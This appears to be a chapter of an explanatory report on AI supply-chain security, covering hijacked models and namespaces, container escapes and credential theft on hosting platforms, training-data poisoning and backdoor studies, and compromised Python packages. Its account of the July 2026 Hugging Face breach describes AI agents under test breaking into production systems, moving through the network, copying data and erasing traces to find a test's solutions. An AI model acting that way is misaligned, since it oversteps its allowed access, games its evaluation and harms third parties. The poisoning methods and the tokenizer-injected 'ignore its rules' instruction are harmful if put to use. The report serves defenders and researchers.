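The evidence for the theft of AWS keys is firmer. Researchers at Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen keys about four and a half hours after the first data left victims' machines. The attackers checked whether the keys gave access to language models on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, probably to run them at the victims' expense. In a few cases they also listed the victim's users and permissions. Wiz did not report that the attackers changed any models.

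On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key, and in November it began signing images without a stored key. Both steps make it harder to steal a signing key, but the October attackers did not need to steal one.

### Abandoned names on Hugging Face

An attacker can also take over a name without breaking into an account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again. The new owner could then upload a model under the same full name as an old one, and every program that still used that name would download the new model. Unit 42 calls this model namespace reuse.

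The risk depends on what happened to the original model. If it disappeared along with the account, programs that need it stop working, which gives someone a reason to investigate. If the organisation first transferred the model to another account, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Programs keep working, so users have no reason to update their code. Once a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model, the redirect ends and users get the stranger's model without an error.

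Unit 42 tested this on two cloud platforms that offer Hugging Face models in their catalogues. In Google's Vertex AI, the researchers found several models that Google still marked as verified for use, although the original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that opened a remote shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained control of the container it ran in, which was separate from the rest of Google's cloud and had limited permissions.

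The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers gained the permissions of the endpoint that ran the model. Those permissions could have given an attacker a starting point inside a customer's Azure environment. A customer on either platform could have chosen the model from the provider's catalogue without visiting Hugging Face.

These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed the malicious code from both models afterwards. They did not report any real attack of this kind or stolen customer data. They found thousands of public code repositories, including some well-known projects, that referred to models under names a stranger could claim. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, also listed several such models.

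Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose original account no longer exists, and prevents customers from deploying them. This should catch most abandoned names, but if the scan looks only for missing accounts, it will miss any name that a stranger re-registers before the next scan. The scan also covers only Google's catalogue, so it doesn't protect customers whose own scripts download models directly from the hub.

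Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it doesn't describe a similar change by either company and says that the risk remains. A customer can avoid this risk by requesting an exact revision of a model, because a stranger who takes over the name can't supply different files under the same revision identifier.

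## What can one customer's upload do to a shared platform?

When Unit 42 deployed its hostile model on Vertex AI, the way Google had set up its machines kept the model inside a container with few permissions. On other platforms, a single upload gave security researchers much deeper access, and in July 2026 it did the same for a real intruder.

### How customers share machines

The kitchenware firm's classifier needs a processor for a fraction of a second whenever a review arrives. A machine reserved for it would sit idle most of the day, and machines with graphics processors are expensive. Providers therefore run many customers' jobs on the same machines, which is called multi-tenancy.

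Many platforms use Kubernetes to run customers' jobs. It puts each job in a container and starts it on a machine with enough room in a *cluster*, or group of machines. Containers are kept separate from one another, but those on the same machine normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts containers, can let a program escape its container and gain access to the machine.

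Customers also share some of the provider's own software. A *worker* is a program that processes waiting jobs, such as converting uploaded datasets so that visitors can search them. To read the upload and save the result, the worker needs a *service credential*, a key or token that one program uses to prove its identity to another. Machines download container images from a store called an *image registry*.

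An attack that starts with an upload usually goes through three steps:

1. The upload runs code on one of the provider's machines.
2. The code finds a credential with too many permissions, or an internal service that doesn't ask for a login.
3. The attacker uses it to reach other customers' data, or the systems that serve all customers.

An attacker can often take the first step, running code on the platform, without exploiting a flaw. Training services run customers' programs by design, and loading a pickle model can run code too. A provider of these services has to assume that some of the code on its machines is hostile, so its security depends mainly on what that code can reach.

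### A model and an application on Hugging Face

In 2024, researchers at Wiz tried this on Hugging Face, which runs models as well as storing them. They copied GPT-2, an older public language model, and changed its pickle file so that loading it opened a remote shell. They uploaded the result as a private model and requested a prediction through the Inference API, a feature for trying out models on the site. When Hugging Face's computers loaded the file, the researchers could run commands on them. Hugging Face ran pickle files even when its scanners had marked them as dangerous, because many users relied on the format.

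The researchers then made a more convenient version that answered ordinary questions as the real GPT-2 would, but ran commands when a message contained a chosen keyword.

The researchers' code was running in a container in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. Each machine in the cluster can request information about itself and temporary credentials from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. Only the machine needed these credentials, but programs inside its containers could request them too. The researchers requested them and obtained the machine's identity.

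To use that identity in the cluster, they also needed the cluster's name. After a few wrong guesses, they found that the same identity let them list the company's machines, whose labels included the name. Acting as one of the cluster's machines, they then listed the containers running in the cluster and read the secrets (stored passwords and keys) that belonged to their own job. According to Wiz, these secrets would have let an attacker move further through the cluster.

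Wiz's accounts differ on how far the researchers went. The original article says that they could have gained access to other customers' models. A later entry in Wiz's incident database says that they did, and that they also gained access to other customers' datasets and applications. The original is safer to rely on because it describes each step, and none involves opening another customer's model. The researchers showed that they could run code, take over a machine's identity and read secrets, with cross-tenant access a likely next step.

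The researchers also studied Spaces, where customers host web applications. A customer supplies a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container image. Some instructions run while Hugging Face builds the image, and others run when the application starts. The researchers first put their code in the start instructions, where it ran in a tightly restricted environment. They then moved it to the build instructions, where it ran in a different environment with a connection to an internal image registry.

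That registry also held other customers' images, and it didn't limit each build to its own. The researchers' build could download and overwrite every image there. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy, which the platform would have run the next time it started that application. The victim's source code would have stayed clean, as it did in the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM. Wiz describes this attack as possible but doesn't claim to have replaced anyone's image.

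Wiz recommended that Hugging Face limit how far the metadata service's replies travel through the network, so that they reach the machine but not the containers on it. It also recommended requiring a login for the registry, even though the registry was internal.

In its reply, Hugging Face said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit and had more strictly separated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems. It didn't describe the repair to the registry. Hugging Face had begun to use Wiz's security products by then, so both companies had a commercial reason to present the work as a success. Wiz said Hugging Face's annual penetration test, in which testers try to break in with the owner's permission, would check the repairs.

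### SAP AI Core

SAP, a business software company, lets customers train and run models on its cloud through its AI Core service. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, describes what researchers reached from an account with basic permissions. They began by submitting a training job containing their own code, as any customer may.

SAP had restricted such jobs in two ways. A check on new containers refused requests for dangerous privileges, and each job's network traffic went through a proxy, a program running beside the job that blocked most connections. But the check didn't block two settings. One let the job look into the proxy's processes, where the researchers found an access token. The other let the job run under the proxy's user ID, which was exempt from the traffic rules.

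The job could now reach SAP's internal network, where several services did not ask for a login:

- Six shared file stores contained customers' code and training data, with a folder for each customer.
- A logging service gave out its settings, which included the keys to a large collection of logs.
- A tool for installing software on the cluster gave out keys to SAP's image registry. It also accepted installation requests, and the researchers used it to start a container with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

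With those rights, they could read the credentials customers had stored with the service, such as keys to their own AWS accounts and databases. An attacker could have used these credentials to move from SAP into the customers' other systems.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP repaired one on 16 February, but the researchers got around the repair 12 days later with two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May. Wiz states that no customer data was compromised. The researchers themselves had listed customers' files, so Wiz presumably means that no criminal used the flaws.

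### The flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit

At SAP, the researchers found a gap in the network rules that let them reach services that trusted anyone on the internal network, so they didn't have to break out of a container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, from July 2025, describes a failure of the container itself.

Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to their host machine's graphics processors, and many hosted AI services depend on it. Whenever a container started, the toolkit ran a setup program outside the container with full rights over the machine. This program took some of its settings from the container's image, so an attacker could write an image that made it load the attacker's code with the same rights. On a shared machine, that would have exposed the models and data of every customer with a job there.

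Wiz demonstrated the takeover on a vulnerable machine but did not report using it against a cloud provider. It had submitted the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. The flaw is rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. A CISA assessment in MITRE's record lists no known exploitation, but CISA made it on 18 July, one day after Wiz published the details, so it is very little evidence about whether attackers used the flaw later.

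Wiz advises operators to start by patching machines that run images from untrusted or public sources. Operators often patch internet-facing machines first, but this attack arrives inside an image, so it also works on machines that can't be reached from outside.

### Is the problem general?

Besides the weaknesses at Hugging Face, Wiz has reported ways into customer data at two other hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. A year before CVE-2025-23266, it found a similar flaw in Nvidia's toolkit.

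However, these cases don't show what share of platforms has the problem. They all come from Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, chose its own targets and published its successes. Wiz doesn't say how many platforms its researchers tried and failed to break into. In at least one case, Unit 42's test on Vertex AI, the container appears to have worked as intended.

It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machine learning. Wiz argues that AI services are more susceptible because they run customers' code by definition, but ordinary web hosting does that too. Its other explanation, that AI companies have grown too quickly for their security to keep up, is plausible but hard to test. Engineers may also build weaker barriers around files they think of as data, and the most serious known attack on Hugging Face did begin with a dataset.

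### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, a few days after the company found an intrusion into its production systems. Its fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test's solutions.

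Both accounts trace the entry to the workers that process uploaded datasets. The July 16 report described two ways a malicious dataset had run code on a worker. The later timeline, whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), corrected this to say that only one ran code, while the other let the agents read files. Both used the same loader, a program that reads a dataset according to the settings that come with it.

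The file-reading method used HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can refer to another file for part of its data. The agents' dataset pointed to files on the worker itself, and the loader returned their contents as if they were data. This gave the agents the worker's secrets and tokens. It also gave them its source code, which probably helped them plan the next step. They then put code into a template in the dataset's settings, and the loader executed it.

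According to the security-software company Elastic, the agents had first tried a simpler approach, which was to make the loader fetch information from the cloud's metadata service. The loader refused because it accepted only addresses on an approved list. The list apparently didn't restrict code already running on the worker, since Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* lists use of the metadata service among the agents' later steps.

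Akamai, which sells network and security services, describes those steps in order. The agents used the metadata service to get the machine's credentials, much as Wiz's researchers had done two years earlier. They then started a container with access to all the machine's files, which gave them control of the machine. Next, they found a credential that was valid for everything rather than just one task, and used a stolen key to join the company's private internal network. According to the timeline's summary, they also got into the systems that manage Hugging Face's source code.

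Hugging Face may have made the repairs it announced in 2024 even though the metadata problem returned. Those repairs concerned the areas where models run and may not have covered the dataset workers.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
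|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation and setting up channels for remote control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring the systems |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through the cluster and network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source-code systems |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying out data, securing further access and removing traces |

About two-thirds of the actions fell on the weekend. The actions spanned four and a half days, but some of the early ones took place outside Hugging Face. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the timeline's opening, which gives the time inside Hugging Face as roughly two and a half days.

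#### What the agents reached

On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had seen any customer data. According to the later timeline, the agents opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with the test, and read some operational records about searches of the dataset service. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and found its container images and published packages clean.

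*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, warns that even if a company finds that nobody released an unauthorised package, an intruder may still have had the access needed to release one. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* notes that the agents could reach the source-code systems, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised release. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the incident is also incomplete, because it relies partly on the agents' own logs, which the company could only partly recover, and the company decoded most but not all of the agents' encrypted instructions.

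Even so, the finding is probably right, because the agents were apparently looking for test solutions and would have gained nothing by altering a public model. A criminal with the same access would have had a strong reason to alter one, since many companies' programs download from the hub automatically.

Hugging Face closed both routes through the loader, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had taken. It tightened its rules about which containers may start in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach an engineer within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

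None of the agents' methods was new, and Akamai remarks that none would have stood out in a security test in 2015. The agents were more unusual in their speed and in their persistence in trying many small variations over a weekend.

### Isolation and its cost

Isolation means letting the code in one job reach as little as possible outside it. In its article on the Nvidia flaw, Wiz warns that "containers are not a strong security barrier" and advises providers to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an attacker who uses the Nvidia flaw gains control only of a machine that holds their own jobs. They would need another flaw, in the software that separates virtual machines, to reach other customers.

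A virtual machine doesn't protect other customers if the code inside it can use a credential that opens their data. The researchers at SAP would have found the same open file stores from a virtual machine once they could reach the internal network. Providers therefore also have to limit what each credential allows. A worker that converts one dataset needs to read that dataset and save the result, but not to list the company's machines or read a cluster's secrets.

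Credentials can also be set to expire quickly, which limits how long stolen copies work but protects less well against a fast intruder. On 11 July, the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour, so even a one-hour token would have given them time to do a lot. Code still running on a worker can often request a new token when the old one expires.

Throwing away the worker after each job deals with part of that problem. *下載 dataset 的那一刻，你其實已經在執行第三方程式* (ryanvale, 2026), a practitioner's post responding to the breach, recommends starting every job from a read-only image and giving it only the folders it needs. The platform deletes the worker and its temporary files when the job ends. An intruder then has to get in again for the next job, unless they have already moved to another machine.

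The third measure is to block network connections by default and permit only those that a job needs. A platform could limit a dataset worker to the site that supplies the data and the store that receives the result. The worker would then be unable to reach the metadata service, internal tools, or most of the public websites through which an intruder might send instructions or stolen data.

Such rules work only if the provider enforces them somewhere the customer's code can't influence. At SAP, the customer could choose a setting that exempted the job from the rules. Permitted connections can also carry stolen data. In the July breach, the agents sent the output of their commands out through Hugging Face's own interface and through datasets they controlled. A dataset worker on that platform could hardly function without a connection to the hub.

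These safeguards cost money and are inconvenient. Separate virtual machines use extra memory, take time to start and leave more processors idle. With narrow credentials, someone has to work out which permissions each program needs and update them when the program changes. Legitimate jobs fail if a permission they need is missing.

Blocking outgoing connections would break the kitchenware firm's notebook, which installs its packages from the internet. According to ryanvale, this is a common reason teams leave outgoing traffic open. The provider can instead keep its own copies of approved packages or build them into the image, but then it has to keep those copies up to date.

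In its reply to Wiz, Hugging Face said it had considered banning pickle but decided to keep supporting it, with scanning, warnings and stricter separation. It called this choice "a burden on our engineering and security teams", though it has given no figures, and complained that larger technology companies had contributed little.

Customers can sometimes pay for more isolation. Hugging Face, for example, sells endpoints on dedicated machines alongside its shared service. A dedicated endpoint would keep other customers' hostile models off the kitchenware firm's machine, but the firm would still depend on any registries, dataset workers and internal networks the provider shares among customers. The firm can also limit the keys it gives the platform. If a key only lets the training job read one storage folder, an intruder who steals it can't use it to open the firm's other files.

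## What can an attacker change through an open dataset?

In the July breach, the agents used datasets to attack Hugging Face's computers. To poison models through a public dataset, an attacker first has to get altered examples into it. People often build and share these datasets in ways that let a stranger do that after the maintainers have finished checking.

### How people make and reuse public datasets

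The kitchenware firm's dataset, SST-2, is small enough to share as files. The datasets behind large models can have billions of entries, far too many to check one by one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) divides them into two kinds. A distributed dataset is a list of web links with a caption or label for each. LAION-5B, for example, lists the addresses of five billion images. These would fill several hundred terabytes, and many are private or under copyright, so the maintainers publish only the list and each user downloads the images from the original websites. A centralized dataset is a snapshot, a copy of many pages made at a particular time, which its curator publishes as files. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a project that copies much of the public web, regularly release new snapshots.

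Many datasets are mixtures or subsets of others. LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from a larger LAION list. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, the model from which DistilBERT derives. A malicious edit in the Wikipedia snapshot used to train BERT could therefore have influenced the firm's classifier.

Attackers can also exploit the way a dataset is prepared. Hu and colleagues, who traced the supply chain of language models in 2024, point out that automatic selection tools may favour examples on which a model's predictions are uncertain, so an attacker can create poisoned examples designed to be selected. Simple cleaning rules miss examples written to satisfy them, and many labelling tools are themselves models that an attacker can fool. The paper doesn't measure how often these attacks work. Carlini and colleagues measured two ways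 of changing a dataset's contents.

### Split-view poisoning

In *split-view poisoning*, the content behind a link changes between the maintainer's visit and the user's download. The list stays the same, so checking it doesn't reveal the change. An attacker can arrange this cheaply because website owners only rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and put a different image at the old address. The attacker can't change the caption, because it is stored in the list.

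In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, and they later added three datasets released in 2023. They counted a domain as buyable only if a seller offered it at the normal registration price, so they excluded domains that speculators already owned.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
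| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
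| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older datasets generally have more dead links, but new ones can have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

An attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M for no more than $60 a year at 2023 prices. That is 40,800 of about 408 million images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, the attacker could control at least 204,000 images.

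To test whether so few images could matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 of them, about 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy and trained a model on it. In one experiment, they tried to make the model give a chosen image a wrong label, which worked 60% of the time. In another, they tried to make an image filter treat a chosen image as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable, which worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers chose their 1,000 images from domains that cost $1,000 in total. At the average price, that many images would cost about $1.50, but an attacker needs images whose captions suit the purpose and has to buy whole domains.

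The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker takes over the domain. To count such downloads, the researchers rented six expired domains for each of the original datasets and monitored the requests without serving any images. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

### Frontrunning poisoning

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time rarely ends up in a snapshot. In *frontrunning poisoning*, the attacker edits a page shortly before the curator copies it into a snapshot. The snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers undo it soon afterwards.

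An attacker who wants an edit to appear in a snapshot of the English Wikipedia does best to make it just before the article is copied. A volunteer may undo an earlier edit before the copy is made, and a later edit will not be included. Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day, and Wikipedia published their progress. An article copied five hours into one snapshot would therefore be copied about five hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within about an hour.

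The researchers studied 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to estimate how often an edit would survive. About 32% of the corrections they identified took more than an hour. Combining these delays with the errors in their predictions, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

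The researchers made no edits, and nobody could realistically alter 6.5% of Wikipedia at once, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. The estimate is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the dataset. An attacker would then need about 15 attempts for each success, and could improve the odds by choosing articles that few people watch.

### Hashes and delayed snapshots

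A cryptographic *hash* is a digital fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If a maintainer publishes the hash of each image, the user's download program can recompute it and discard any image that has changed. By 2024, six of the datasets included such hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had seen.

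The change did not spread to every dataset. The three from 2023 still had no hashes, even though they appeared after the researchers had first published their warning. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but most of the popular download scripts did not check them.

Users also have a reason to leave the check off, because it rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a strict check would leave only about a third of the dataset. Most of the mismatches were probably harmless. COYO-700M uses perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a different image with the same perceptual hash.

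A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. A poisoned Wikipedia snapshot would pass the check because the malicious edit was already in it. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody had kept the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download, and any image that had changed before then would also pass.

Frontrunning needs a different defence. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. If volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to notice vandalism, a malicious edit made at a random time would then miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a one-day hold would remove about 90% of the vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold. Wikimedia,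 which runs the encyclopedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers don't report that it changed the procedure.

### The 250-document study

Until 2025, most researchers assumed that to poison a language model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. The team was mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

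The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The team wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

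The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. They had similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service, so the finding also applies to customers who train on a platform.

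#### Why the count matters

If 250 malicious documents are enough to attack a model of any size, developers gain no protection by training on more data. Larger datasets also take text from more sources, which gives an attacker more places to insert those documents. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker needs 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. Under that assumption, a model trained on ten times as much text would require ten times as many documents, so using more data would give some protection.

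The attacker still has to get the 250 documents into the training data. Anthropic argues in its own account of the study that this was always the main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. If a developer uses only one in a hundred of the attacker's pages, the attacker needs to create 25,000 pages to get 250 included. Expired domains and well-timed edits are useful to attackers because they make inclusion more likely.

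#### What the study left open

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated task such as stealing data. The biggest model tested was also far smaller than the leading models.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive *post-training*, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

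### Backdoors that survive later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included poisoned data. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it saw a trigger.

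When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor survived all later training. The team gave the 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the harmful command. The success rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters and 92.7% when it was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The smallest model reached only 13.1% with the ordinary trigger. The backdoor did not noticeably reduce the models' performance on normal tasks.

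This shows that poisoning can plant a dangerous behaviour, but not that 250 documents can do it. At 0.1%, the poison was roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full amount in a comparable run. Each figure comes from a single model. The low-dose runs used only the rare trigger, so it is unknown how few documents would be enough with the ordinary trigger, which was much more effective.

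The experiment also can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage matters, because every model was trained on the same amount of text. It suggests that larger models may be easier to poison at a given percentage, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

### When the percentage does matter

An attacker may simply want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poisoning increases a model's error on clean text. They used perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the text harder to predict. If ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly follow

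Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For a given model and training time, the damage therefore depends on the share of poisoned data, and a fixed number of bad documents does less harm as the dataset grows.

The exponent a puzzled the researchers because it was not a whole number. They proved that it would normally be 2 in a broad class of smooth mathematical models, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. They suggest that rare but informative examples cause the difference, though this is still a hypothesis for real language models.

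These results are consistent with the 250-document study. In a backdoor attack, the clean text seldom contains the trigger, so it has little effect on how the model responds to it. Ordinary language ability depends on the whole dataset, where millions of good documents dilute the effect of a few hundred bad ones.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can still change how a model behaves after fine-tuning, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael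 and to none of the others.

Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. The researchers attribute this to the name and the task always occurring together in the poisoned data, so nothing in that data teaches the model to connect the behaviour with the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, so the model can learn from the difference that the name is the trigger.

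The same thing happened with a small image classifier, which is closer to the kitchenware firm's case. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained model then misclassified 9.8% of other digits that had the patch. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it misclassified 60.5% of them.

Clean data unrelated to the task weakened the effect of the poisoning. If there were too few poisoned examples, they had no effect no matter how much clean data the researchers added. Souly and colleagues had paired every poisoned example in their Llama experiment with a similar clean one, which may be why extra data made so little difference there.

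A firm that combines a public dataset with its own reviews could accidentally supply the missing contrast. If the firm first tested the public dataset by training a model on it alone, that model might behave perfectly. Clarke and colleagues therefore warn against separately checking or filtering datasets that will later be combined.

### Filtering and deduplication

Developers of large models clean web pages before training on them. They remove text that looks like nonsense and delete repeated passages (deduplication). This would probably remove some poisoned documents. The documents in the 250-document study ended in hundreds of random tokens, which a filter for readable text should detect. If an attacker posted one page 250 times, deduplication would delete most of the copies.

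The poison used by Hu, Hu and colleagues would be much harder to find. They had a language model write documents on 10,000 technical topics in up to 50 styles, so few would look like copies. In the more effective version, each document stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose, as if describing a routine feature. A version with sample conversations, which a filter could recognise by their format, reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger. Searching for the trigger may not help either. The team cites work by Bouaziz and others showing that the trigger need not appear in the training text.

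Filtering is also harder when an attack needs only a few documents. If 250 are enough and the attacker plants 2,500, a filter that removes 90% of them still leaves 250. If the attacker plants 25,000, the filter has to remove more than 99% of them without discarding large amounts of good text.

Developers can instead rely more on sources they trust, or accept a caption only if several independent websites use it for the same image. Both methods make the attack harder, but they also exclude unusual material that may appear in only one place. Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage overall, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can examine the data afterwards. The kitchenware firm lacks this advantage because it does not hold DistilBERT's training data.

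### Known victims

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They looked for one by searching CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found only one, which a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used expired domains against those two datasets by 2022, but the search would have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

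The studies from 2025 and 2026 don't identify a harmed product either. The researchers trained or fine-tuned all the poisoned models themselves for the purpose. Because backdoors are hard to notice, the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for stolen passwords. Nobody can yet say whether this has happened outside a laboratory, or how often.

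## How can compromised software weaken the model itself?

An attacker who controls a package in a running program can change the model's answers directly, without touching the data or the weights, whereas a poisoned dataset has no effect until someone trains a model on it. The hijacked versions of LiteLLM searched for passwords and sent them to an outside address, and monitoring tools can look for both actions. Gao and colleagues describe an attack that is harder to notice, in which malicious code changes a few values in memory to make the model easier to fool or copy. The code steals no files and opens no connections.

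The threat model assumes that the attacker has already got code into one of the service's dependencies. It also assumes that the owner watches for unusual network traffic and suspicious requests to the operating system, and has installed defences against known attacks on models.

### How one Python package changes another

The operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory. All the Python packages in one process share that memory, and Python does little to isolate them from one another. Any package can change which function a name refers to, including a name defined in another package.

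Python also loads each package once per process and reuses that copy. If a compromised package loads PyTorch and alters something in it, the firm's own script gets the altered copy. Gao and colleagues illustrate this by changing PyTorch's value for pi to 3.0.

Variables inside a function are harder to reach because they exist only while the function runs. But when the firm's function calls one in the compromised package, the called function can trace the chain of functions waiting for it to finish and change their variables, including ones that were not passed to it.

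A package meant only to draw progress bars could therefore alter the function that classifies the kitchenware firm's reviews. The attacker could also write the change in C and publish only the compiled file, which is much harder to read than Python.

### Triggers, resizing and confidence scores

The simplest way for compromised software to weaken a model is to add a backdoor. The compromised package replaces the model's prediction function with one that first checks the input. If a few pixels have secret values, the new function returns the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it passes the input to the original function. The weights file stays the same, so its digital fingerprint still matches. The trigger can also be fainter than in an ordinary backdoor, because the model doesn't have to learn to recognise it.

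In a language model, the attacker can instead replace the tokenizer with one that adds a sentence to every prompt, instructing the model to ignore its rules if the user mentions a secret word. A filter that checks what the user typed would miss this sentence because the tokenizer adds it afterwards.

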